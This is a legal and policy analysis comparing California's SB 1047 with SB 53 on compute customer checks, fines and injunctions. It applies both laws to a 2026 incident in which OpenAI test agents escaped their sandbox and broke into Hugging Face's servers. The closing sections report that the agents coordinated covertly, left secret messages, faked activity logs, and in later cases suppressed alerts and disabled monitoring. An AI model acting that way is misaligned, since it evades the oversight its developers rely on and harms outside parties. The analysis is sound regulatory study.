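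As written, the rule depended on an official asking operators for information about their customers. It would have worked much better if it had required operators to notify the state when a customer seemed to be training a covered model.

Critics objected to the effect on privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in a letter about the March 2024 draft that the bill did not make clear how officials could demand customers' records or the shutdown of a model (EFF, 2024). The group feared "troublesome government control" over models that people were using legally. The final bill dealt with part of this by letting companies give corporate contact details, and it did not let officials demand a shutdown from an operator. But the Attorney General could still ask for records without a warrant or even a suspicion.

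The checks would have been a fairly small intrusion on individuals, since hardly anyone rents $100 million of computing power for personal use, but companies had more to worry about. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. A start-up might therefore have had to tell Google that it planned to train a competitor to Google's own model. Earlier drafts would have required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and banned some kinds of discrimination between customers, but the final bill dropped those protections and kept the customer checks.

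The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, called the customer checks "extremely intrusive" and warned that they could drive customers away from American cloud companies. It also complained that operators would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The final bill used the word "train", and intent to train is easier to judge from the number of chips a customer rents and how the customer connects them.

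A company with something to hide might have moved a huge training run overseas to avoid SB 1047's customer checks, which were meant for such companies. An honest company probably would not have moved just to avoid giving its name and bank account. Moving to a large operator's data center in Texas might not have avoided the checks, because the largest operators do business in California. But California could have done little to enforce the rule against a foreign operator with no presence in the United States.

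The Chamber also argued that cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms without being covered by the bill. This is a strong objection to the customer checks, because developers keep getting the same abilities from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. A cluster at the legal threshold, running at 40 percent utilization, could perform that many operations in about a week. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but operators would have to check many more ordinary customers, which would strengthen the privacy objection.

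### The federal proposals

The federal government had proposed its own customer checks before SB 1047 existed. On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The National Law Review traces the proposal to an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2021 and another that President Biden issued in October 2023. SB 1047's list of information to collect closely follows the 2021 order.

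The federal proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to an unknown American start-up. But it did not limit identity checks to customers with very large amounts of computing power, so a foreign thief who rented one server would have had to show real or fake identification. It would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity, whereas SB 1047 only required operators to keep records in case the Attorney General asked for them.

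The Commerce Department invited comments until April 29, 2024, and planned to write a final rule after that, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). It apparently never wrote one, as AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy of the document from March 2025, still lists the rule as a proposal. In January 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's order but left his own in place.

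Since then, federal policymakers have paid more attention to whether China can use American chips remotely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat cloud computing services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy a chip may therefore be able to rent time on one.

Representative Gabe Amo told the House in January 2026 that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had tried to limit this, but that Trump rescinded it. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on global access to AI chips without giving a reason, according to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported that the department released an interim final rule in November to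 close a loophole in its chip controls.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a license before a foreign person uses controlled technology over a network, if the department decides the access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga said that those who can't buy the technology shouldn't be able to rent it either.

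The Remote Access Security Act could also reach a Chinese company that rented American chips in another country's data center, which California would have struggled to do. The bill does not require cloud companies to identify their customers, but they could hardly obey a licensing rule without knowing which customers were foreign. Latham & Watkins noted after the House vote that the bill was waiting for the Senate Banking Committee. In June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it.

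Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Neither bill would help California find an American start-up training a dangerous model on rented chips.

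## Penalties tied to harm and the power to seek an injunction

SB 1047 relied on the Attorney General for nearly all its enforcement, and section 22606 set out the remedies the state could have sought in court. The best-known was a fine based on the cost of training the model, available only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before anyone was hurt. SB 53 has a much smaller fine that does not depend on harm, and it does not list an injunction the state could seek against a dangerous model.

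### What section 22606 allowed

According to AGORA's copy of the bill, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used to train the model for a developer's first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later violation. Either fine would have required a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

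This threshold was much lower than critical harm. A violation that caused a single broken arm would have met it, although a court could then have set a fine far below the maximum.

SB 1047 did not define "imminent risk". If a company had released a model that could easily help someone poison a city's water supply, the Attorney General would have argued that the risk was imminent because any user might try it tomorrow. The company would have replied that nobody was known to be planning an attack, and the fine would have depended on which argument won.

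The bill calculated training cost from average cloud prices at the time of training, instead of using the developer's own figure as an earlier version had. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi welcomed the change as a way to avoid "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's habit of making profitable films look unprofitable on paper. Under the earlier version, a developer that owned its chips could have claimed that training cost it little more than electricity.

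Since a covered model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million. The maximum was less clear for large fine-tunes. If a court counted only the cost of fine-tuning, the maximum first fine for a $12 million fine-tune would have been $1.2 million.

Cluster operators and auditors had separate limits.

| Who pays | Maximum fine | Harm or imminent threat needed? |
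| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer under SB 1047 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Yes |
| Cluster operator under SB 1047 | $50,000, then $100,000, and $10 million in total for related violations | No |
| Auditor under SB 1047 | $10 million in total for related violations | No |
| Large frontier developer under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |

A $50,000 fine for failing to check a customer would have been very small for an operator renting out $130 million of computing power. The operator would have reached the $10 million limit only after about a hundred related violations. The clause on auditors singled out a paragraph about developers publishing the audit report, but was presumably supposed to single out the next one, which banned auditors from knowingly misrepresenting their findings. This error would have mattered little, because the Attorney General could still have fined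 an auditor for any intentional violation.

Besides fines, the Attorney General could have obtained damages, legal costs and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, would have required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, as they usually do under the Civil Code. Ordinary carelessness would not have been enough. Victims could not have sued under SB 1047 and would have had to rely on negligence law.

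Two further clauses made it harder for a developer to avoid paying. The first voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. For example, a developer could not have required a hospital to pay the developer's fines as a condition of using its model.

The second dealt with corporate structure. If a wealthy parent company had put its most dangerous model in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing, a court could have made the whole group pay. The court would have had to find that the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged themselves to limit liability and that the arrangement would otherwise have frustrated the state's claim. A subsidiary set up years earlier for ordinary tax reasons would probably have been safe.

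### SB 53's fine

Section 22757.15 of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only a large frontier developer has to pay it. The fine applies if the developer:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids;
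- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

SB 53 does not fine a company for causing a disaster. If the company follows its framework, tells the truth and reports the disaster on time, it owes nothing under the act, however many people die. A company that breaks its framework can owe $1 million even if nobody is hurt. Some critics have nonetheless described the $1 million maximum as the price of a disaster. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) calculated that, for an event that kills or injures 50 people, it comes to $20,000 per life.

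The act does not explain how to count violations. A company that skipped the same promised test on six models might have broken its framework once or six times, so its maximum fine could be $1 million or $6 million. Even $6 million is small for the five Bay Area companies that San Francisco Public Press expected the act to cover, whose combined market value it put at nearly $5.7 trillion. It also reported that New York's legislature had passed a bill that year that, at the time, allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses.

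SB 53 lacks SB 1047's clause on waivers and corporate structure. A company would be unlikely to restructure itself to avoid a $1 million fine, but the clause would also have protected the state's claim for damages, which could have been thousands of times larger than the fine.

### Violations that hurt nobody

SB 53 is the stronger law in one respect, because it can penalize a company even when no harm results. For example, a company could face a penalty if its framework promised a three-month trial with outside biologists before each release, but it skipped the trial, announced that the results were reassuring, and released a model that turned out to be harmless.

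Under SB 53, the company could be fined up to $2 million for breaking its framework and making a false statement about it. Under SB 1047, it would have broken the law by failing to carry out its protocol as written, but the main fine would not have applied, because the violation caused no harm and posed no imminent threat. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order the company to run the trial and pay the state's legal costs. The company would have risked punishment for contempt of court only if it then disobeyed the order.

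Cutting corners on safety usually causes no harm, so a law that penalizes companies only after something goes wrong will miss most violations. SB 53 allows penalties when a company breaks its own safety commitments, even if no harm results.

The California Legislature's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 notes that late amendments narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The clearest example is the theft of model weights. San Francisco Public Press reports that until September 5, the bill would have required a developer to report a theft that could lead to safety risks. Now the theft must result in death or bodily injury, so a company that hides one cannot be fined for failing to report it until somebody gets hurt.

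SB 1047 would have required the company to report a theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Failing to report it might also have triggered the large fine, since a dangerous model in a criminal's hands is probably an imminent threat.

### Why SB 1047's fines came to depend on harm

Before August 2024, SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer for a violation that hurt nobody. Anthropic was the most prominent company to ask for a change. In its July letter, it proposed replacing "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a "deterrence model", in which the threat of liability would persuade developers to write good safety plans.

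The forum comment *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* quotes the letter's request that lawmakers "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". The commenter found that sentence "particularly concerning". The concern is understandable because some of these catastrophes could kill thousands of people before anyone was held responsible.

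Anthropic feared that state agencies would prescribe the wrong precautions, whereas a company that expects to pay for a disaster can work out how to avoid one. The company also usually knows more about its own models than the state does.

Wiener accepted much of this. Calvin explains that the August 15 amendments addressed concerns about "premature enforcement" by limiting fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The bill also lost its criminal penalties. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) attributes both changes to input from the technology industry.

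Eight of California's representatives in Congress had intervened over the bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls this an unusual move. In an August 19 letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amended bill was clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

Anthropic still had concerns too. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company welcomed the end of the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency whose guidance it had considered too rigid. But the Government Operations Agency could still set binding rules for auditors, which kept some enforcement before harm. In its August letter, Anthropic also wrote that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce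 the whole bill before any harm, and called this "a vector for overreach".

How much protection the bill lost through these amendments depends on whether the threat of paying later really does make companies careful.

### How large does a fine have to be?

Suppose a company trains a model with $500 million of computing power and is deciding whether to install a safeguard that costs $20 million. If it skips the safeguard, it breaks the law. Ignoring everything except the fine, a company that wants to save money will install the safeguard only if

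chance of being fined × size of the fine > $20 million.

| Maximum fine | Chance of being fined at which the safeguard pays for itself |
| --- | --- |
| SB 1047, first violation: $50 million | 40% |
| SB 1047, later violation: $150 million | about 13% |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft: $10 million | never |
| SB 53 as signed: $1 million | never |

A single $1 million fine does not give a company a financial reason to spend $20 million on a safeguard, even if it is certain to be caught. The $10 million fine in the July draft would not have either, so the late cut did not change the incentive to adopt safeguards this expensive.

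But a 40 percent chance of being fined is very high. Under SB 1047, the state could seek a fine only if there was harm or an imminent threat, and it then had to prove its case. If skipping the safeguard led to harm 5 percent of the time, and the state then won the maximum fine half the time, the chance of being fined would be 2.5 percent and the expected fine would be $1.25 million. The fine would have to be $800 million to be enough by itself to deter the company.

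SB 53 does better in this comparison than the size of its fine suggests. If the company had promised the safeguard in its framework, the state could fine it for breaking that promise without waiting for harm. If the state catches half of all broken promises, the expected fine is $500,000, which is 40 percent of the expected fine under SB 1047, even though the maximum fine is only 2 percent as large. Catching half is optimistic without audits, however, and if the state catches one in ten, the expected fine falls to $100,000. A company can also avoid the fine by never promising the safeguard.

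The $1 million fine is better suited to duties that cost little to meet. If filing a report costs $50,000, a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine is enough to make filing worthwhile. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies risks to humanity's survival, told San Francisco Public Press that without any financial penalty, companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply".

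That is too pessimistic, because fines are only part of what a company stands to lose. Suppose the harm would cost victims $2 billion, and they have the same 50 percent chance of winning in court. Expected damages are then $50 million. If the scandal would also cost the company $1 billion in lost business, whether or not anyone won a lawsuit, that adds $50 million to the expected loss. Including fines, the total is about $101 million, so the $20 million safeguard is well worth its cost.

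Nearly all of that $101 million remains under SB 53, which leaves negligence law in place and does not stop customers from leaving. For harms of this size, the loss of SB 1047's fine is therefore less important than it looks. (The loss of its clearer duty of care may matter more, since victims have to prove that the company was careless.)

The calculation also depends on the company's own view of the risk. If its executives believe the chance of harm is 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, their expected loss falls to about $10 million, and they skip the safeguard. People who have spent years building a model and are racing to release it may well be too optimistic. A deterrent does not correct that mistake, but a law requiring the safeguard applies regardless of their estimate.

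Basing the fine on training cost had drawbacks too. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a $300 million model could have owed $30 million for a first violation, while the same fine would have had little effect on a company the size of Google. The maximum fine for an equally dangerous model would also have fallen as computing became cheaper. Under SB 53, however, the start-up cannot be fined at all.

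### Disasters too large to pay for

The threat of having to pay for harm afterward deters companies least from the disasters that SB 1047 was most concerned with, because these could cost more than a company and its insurers can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) and found that it also gives people too little reason to buy insurance, since part of the loss will always fall on others.

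Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The company and its insurers could pay at most $50 billion. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $200 million.

The expected harm to the public is $500 million, so the $200 million safeguard is worth buying. But the most the company can expect to pay is $50 million, even if it is certain to lose in court. If it cares only about money, it won't buy the safeguard. Adding a $150 million fine to what it owes doesn't change this, because the damages would already bankrupt it.

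A high market value offers less protection than it seems to, because investors value AI companies for their future profits, and a company that had just caused a mass-casualty event would lose much of that value before any trial began. SB 1047's clause on corporate structure could have reached a parent company's money, but recovery would still have been limited to what the corporate group had.

The worst disasters might never lead to a lawsuit. A severe pandemic could close the courts for months and kill many of the people who would have sued. If a model escaped human control, damages would not matter. An executive who thinks a disaster would end everything has no reason to fear its legal consequences, although they presumably have other reasons to avoid it.

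Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who criticized SB 1047 for stopping short of strict liability, has proposed a way around this in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). Courts would award large punitive damages for a smaller accident if it showed that the company had risked a disaster too big to pay for. The company would then pay for that risk before any disaster happened, while it still had money.

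In the example above, the company could not pay $450 billion of the possible loss, which comes to $450 million in expected harm. If the same carelessness has a 2 percent chance of causing a small accident, the court would have to charge the company $22.5 billion ($450 million divided by 0.02) for each small accident.

A court seems very unlikely to do this. If the accident itself caused $10 million in damage, the punitive award would be 2,250 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. SB 1047 would not have helped, because it allowed punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

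Shavell's earlier paper, "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), argues more generally that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, while rules enforced before harm work better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, which is why Anthropic and its critics could each make a good case. For the largest disasters, though, the case for rules seems much stronger, since a company's superior knowledge helps the public only if the company has a reason to act on it.

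### Stopping the danger in time

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a judge for an injunction to stop a release. An injunction does not depend on making anyone pay for past harm, so the company's ability to pay would not have mattered.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a court could, for example, have issued an injunction requiring a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk of critical harm before it continued selling the model. A reply in the comments on *Guide to SB 1047* points out that failing to publish a safety protocol would have violated the bill, so a developer could have faced an injunction for it even if it could not be fined.

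Supporters did not expect the state to seek injunctions often. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi expected outsiders to read the published plans, warn companies about weaknesses and apply public pressure first. The injunction was for "sufficiently dire" situations.

The power to seek an injunction had serious limits. The Attorney General had to know about a danger before acting on it, which made the audits, signed statements and unredacted safety plans important to enforcement. A company could have released a model before the state finished writing its request, and if it had published the weights, no order could have undone the release. A judge would also have had to decide quickly whether experts were right about a risk that had not yet caused any harm. Anthropic's worry about overreach was reasonable, because a mistaken order could have kept a useful and safe model off the market for months.

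SB 53 does not give the state the power to seek an injunction, but the state can probably still seek one in some cases under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows injunctions against business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and courts generally treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice. A court could therefore order a company that broke its framework to follow it.

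SB 53 preserves existing legal remedies, so the Attorney General would have the stronger argument if the company objected that the legislature chose a $1 million fine as the only remedy. The same approach might work against a small frontier developer, which cannot be fined under SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law expressly provides for injunctions, which may also help the state. In IT Corp. v. County of Imperial (1983), the California Supreme Court considered a local law with such a provision. It held that once the government shows it will probably win, courts should start by presuming that the possible harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. SB 1047 would have let the state make the same argument directly.

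However, an order to obey SB 53 can require only what SB 53 requires. A judge could make a company run the trial it promised in its framework. If the company had promised only an annual biology quiz, the judge could order it to hold the quiz, and the company could then release the model. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have let the judge stop the release. California's main loss was that ban, which an injunction would have enforced.

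To go further, the state has to argue that dangerous AI development is unlawful for some other reason. One possibility is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares and lets a court order the defendant to end the nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, relies on both nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law. The state argues that the company's conduct is a nuisance because it could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

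Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is also seeking money, including $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and any profits from the alleged violations. It would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53, but a court that counted each misled customer separately could reach a far larger total. Surrendering profits might cost a company more than either bill's fine, since a successful model can earn many times what it cost to train.

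If the courts accept the nuisance argument, California may have a broader power to stop dangerous AI development than SB 53 suggests. But nuisance law was not written with AI models in mind, and a judge may be reluctant to use it against a model that has not yet harmed anyone. The state sued after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. SB 1047 would have made the unreasonable risk itself illegal, so the Attorney General could have gone to court before the first attack.

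## How both texts apply to the 2026 escape of OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack injured nobody, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of it. These facts make the incident a good test of the two California texts, because SB 53 focuses mostly on harm that has already happened, while SB 1047 focused more on risk.

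### What happened

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came out on August 26 with a longer technical report. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and had put them in a sealed environment with no direct internet access. The two models that took part in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, and an internal research model that did most of the damage.

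The agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went looking for them. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack.

The dates matter for both laws. These come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
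| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
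| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of private data. They used other people's accounts on four more services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

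In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the August report revealed the earlier warnings, and OpenAI admitted that some of them should have led to a faster response. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, on most of its internal coding work, but it admitted that it had not run them on the tests involved.

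OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a bit generous, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

### How many incidents?

On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing such behavior and included six reports. In October, the company disclosed four more cases. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. That brought the published total to 19, including nine cases from outside these two batches.

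The 19 cases are only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so they are a poor measure of how often its agents misbehave. The count of 79 other incidents that appeared in December should not be added to the 19, or read as an update to it, unless both counts define an incident the same way. A week of activity by hundreds of agents might be a single incident in one count and dozens in another.

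### The two reporting rules

SB 1047 would have required a developer to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. AGORA's copy of the bill defines this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- a model acts on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights escape or get released by accident;
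- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred, even if nobody was hurt.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's copy of the act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

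- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events on this list. If an escaped model is about to hurt someone but has not yet done so, no deadline applies unless the event qualifies as deception.

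If the break-in counted as an incident under both texts and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the company would have had until July 23 to report it under SB 1047 and until August 4 under SB 53. OpenAI told the public about it on July 21, so neither deadline would have made much difference.

The date of discovery is debatable, though. If the June 27 alert counted as discovery, SB 1047 would have required a report by June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 would have required one by July 12, in the middle of the attack. OpenAI would have argued that the on-call staff did not yet understand what they had found, and that agents scanning the company's own network had not demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. A court might well have agreed. But either reporting rule could have helped Hugging Face only if the alert counted as discovery.

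### Did the break-in meet SB 53's threshold?

At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone stole or tampered with the weights. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but the act counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was injured. The harm was also far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

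It is much less clear whether the escape meets the deception clause. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds every part of that clause uncertain. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that some agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks a lot like using deception to get around monitoring. The investigators published their findings on August 26, sixteen days after Snow spoke.

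The act also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. I think that reading is too broad, and I agree with Arnold and Llerena that the test was designed to measure hacking, not to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Some of the earlier misbehavior happened during training, so the exclusion would not cover it.

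The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. They argue that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and these agents did both. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that its models might now be capable of "real loss of control". A court could rule either way, but the case for reporting is stronger than Snow's answer suggests.

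The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The act exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures than it would have from a mandatory report.

SB 1047's rule would have been easier to meet. The agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed, so the only real dispute would have been whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The last part of SB 53's deception clause is similar, but under SB 1047 the state would not have had to prove deception.

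### SB 1047, provision by provision

If SB 1047 had been in force in July 2026, some of its provisions would clearly have applied to OpenAI, and a court would have had to decide whether others did.

| Question | Likely answer | Clear, or for a court? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Were the models covered? | Very probably | Clear once the state had the training records |
| Did the testing exemption apply? | Probably | For a court |
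| Did OpenAI break the cybersecurity duty? | Probably not | For a court |
| Did OpenAI fail to take reasonable care? | Quite possibly | For a court |
| Did OpenAI need an annual audit? | Yes | Clear, if the models were covered |
| Did OpenAI need the ability to shut the models down? | Yes | Clear, but a court would decide whether it had it |
| Could the state have won a percentage fine? | Only by proving a violation that caused the harm | For a court |

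**Coverage.** OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A leading model of that size very probably took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, though only the training records could confirm this. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, but that would not have exempted it, because the bill's first duties applied before training began.

**The testing exemption.** SB 1047's ban on dangerous models did not apply to use "exclusively related to" training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was using the models to measure their hacking skills, which is a clear case of evaluation. Although the agents attacked Hugging Face on their own, OpenAI was still using them for evaluation.

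The dispute would have been over the word "reasonable". OpenAI could have cited the sealed environment and the unknown flaws. The Attorney General could have cited the company's decision to restart its cybersecurity tests on July 7, two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI had made some repairs by then but had not turned on the monitors. If the exemption had held, the strictest rule in SB 1047 would not have covered the escape.

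The duties that began before training had no such exemption. The cybersecurity duty fits the case badly, though, because it mainly protected the model from outsiders, and the danger here came from the model itself. The duty did cover "misuse" of the model, but that is an odd word for something no person chose to do.

The state's best claim would have been under SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risk. OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but left them off during a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Its staff had also seen warning signs in May and June. A jury could find this careless without knowing much about AI.

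OpenAI would have had two decent defenses. First, it could have argued that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Second, the duty concerned critical harm, so the state would have had to show an unreasonable risk of something like mass casualties or $500 million in damage, not just carelessness about a break-in at one company. The agents' reach across several companies' systems is some evidence of such a risk, but a court would have wanted to hear from experts.

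SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to have its first annual audit during 2026. The audit might not have taken place by July, and an auditor might not have noticed that the monitors did not cover these tests. An audit after the escape would have been more useful, because the auditor would have had to examine OpenAI's safeguards. METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate how well those safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had responded, and OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, according to Mission Local.

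**Shutdown.** SB 1047's shutdown duty would have covered the copies involved because OpenAI controlled them. OpenAI stopped the test soon after the July 19 alert. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model responsible. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

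OpenAI contained the damage in stages, so the ten days from alert to last shutdown do not show how fast it could have stopped everything if it had tried, although ten days does not sound "prompt". The version it found on July 29 is more worrying, because OpenAI had lost track of it and could not have shut it down before finding it.

The more important failure came on June 27, when staff decided not to stop the test. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to write down in advance when it would carry out a full shutdown. The company has since adopted a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

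To fine OpenAI under SB 1047, California would have had to show harm, which included "theft or misappropriation of property". That would have been easy, since the agents took private data and code. It would have been hard to prove that OpenAI had broken one of its duties under the bill and that this had caused the theft. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million.

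### The Attorney General's suit

California found another way to take OpenAI to court when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta had started investigating after the attack and now called it "entirely foreseeable". *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

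Bonta's suit relies on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, and seeks penalties and profits. He argues that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive, and he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. Boone reports that, besides Hugging Face, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in internal use had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

Those later events may fit SB 53's deception clause better than the Hugging Face attack does, because the agents were not being tested at the time. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

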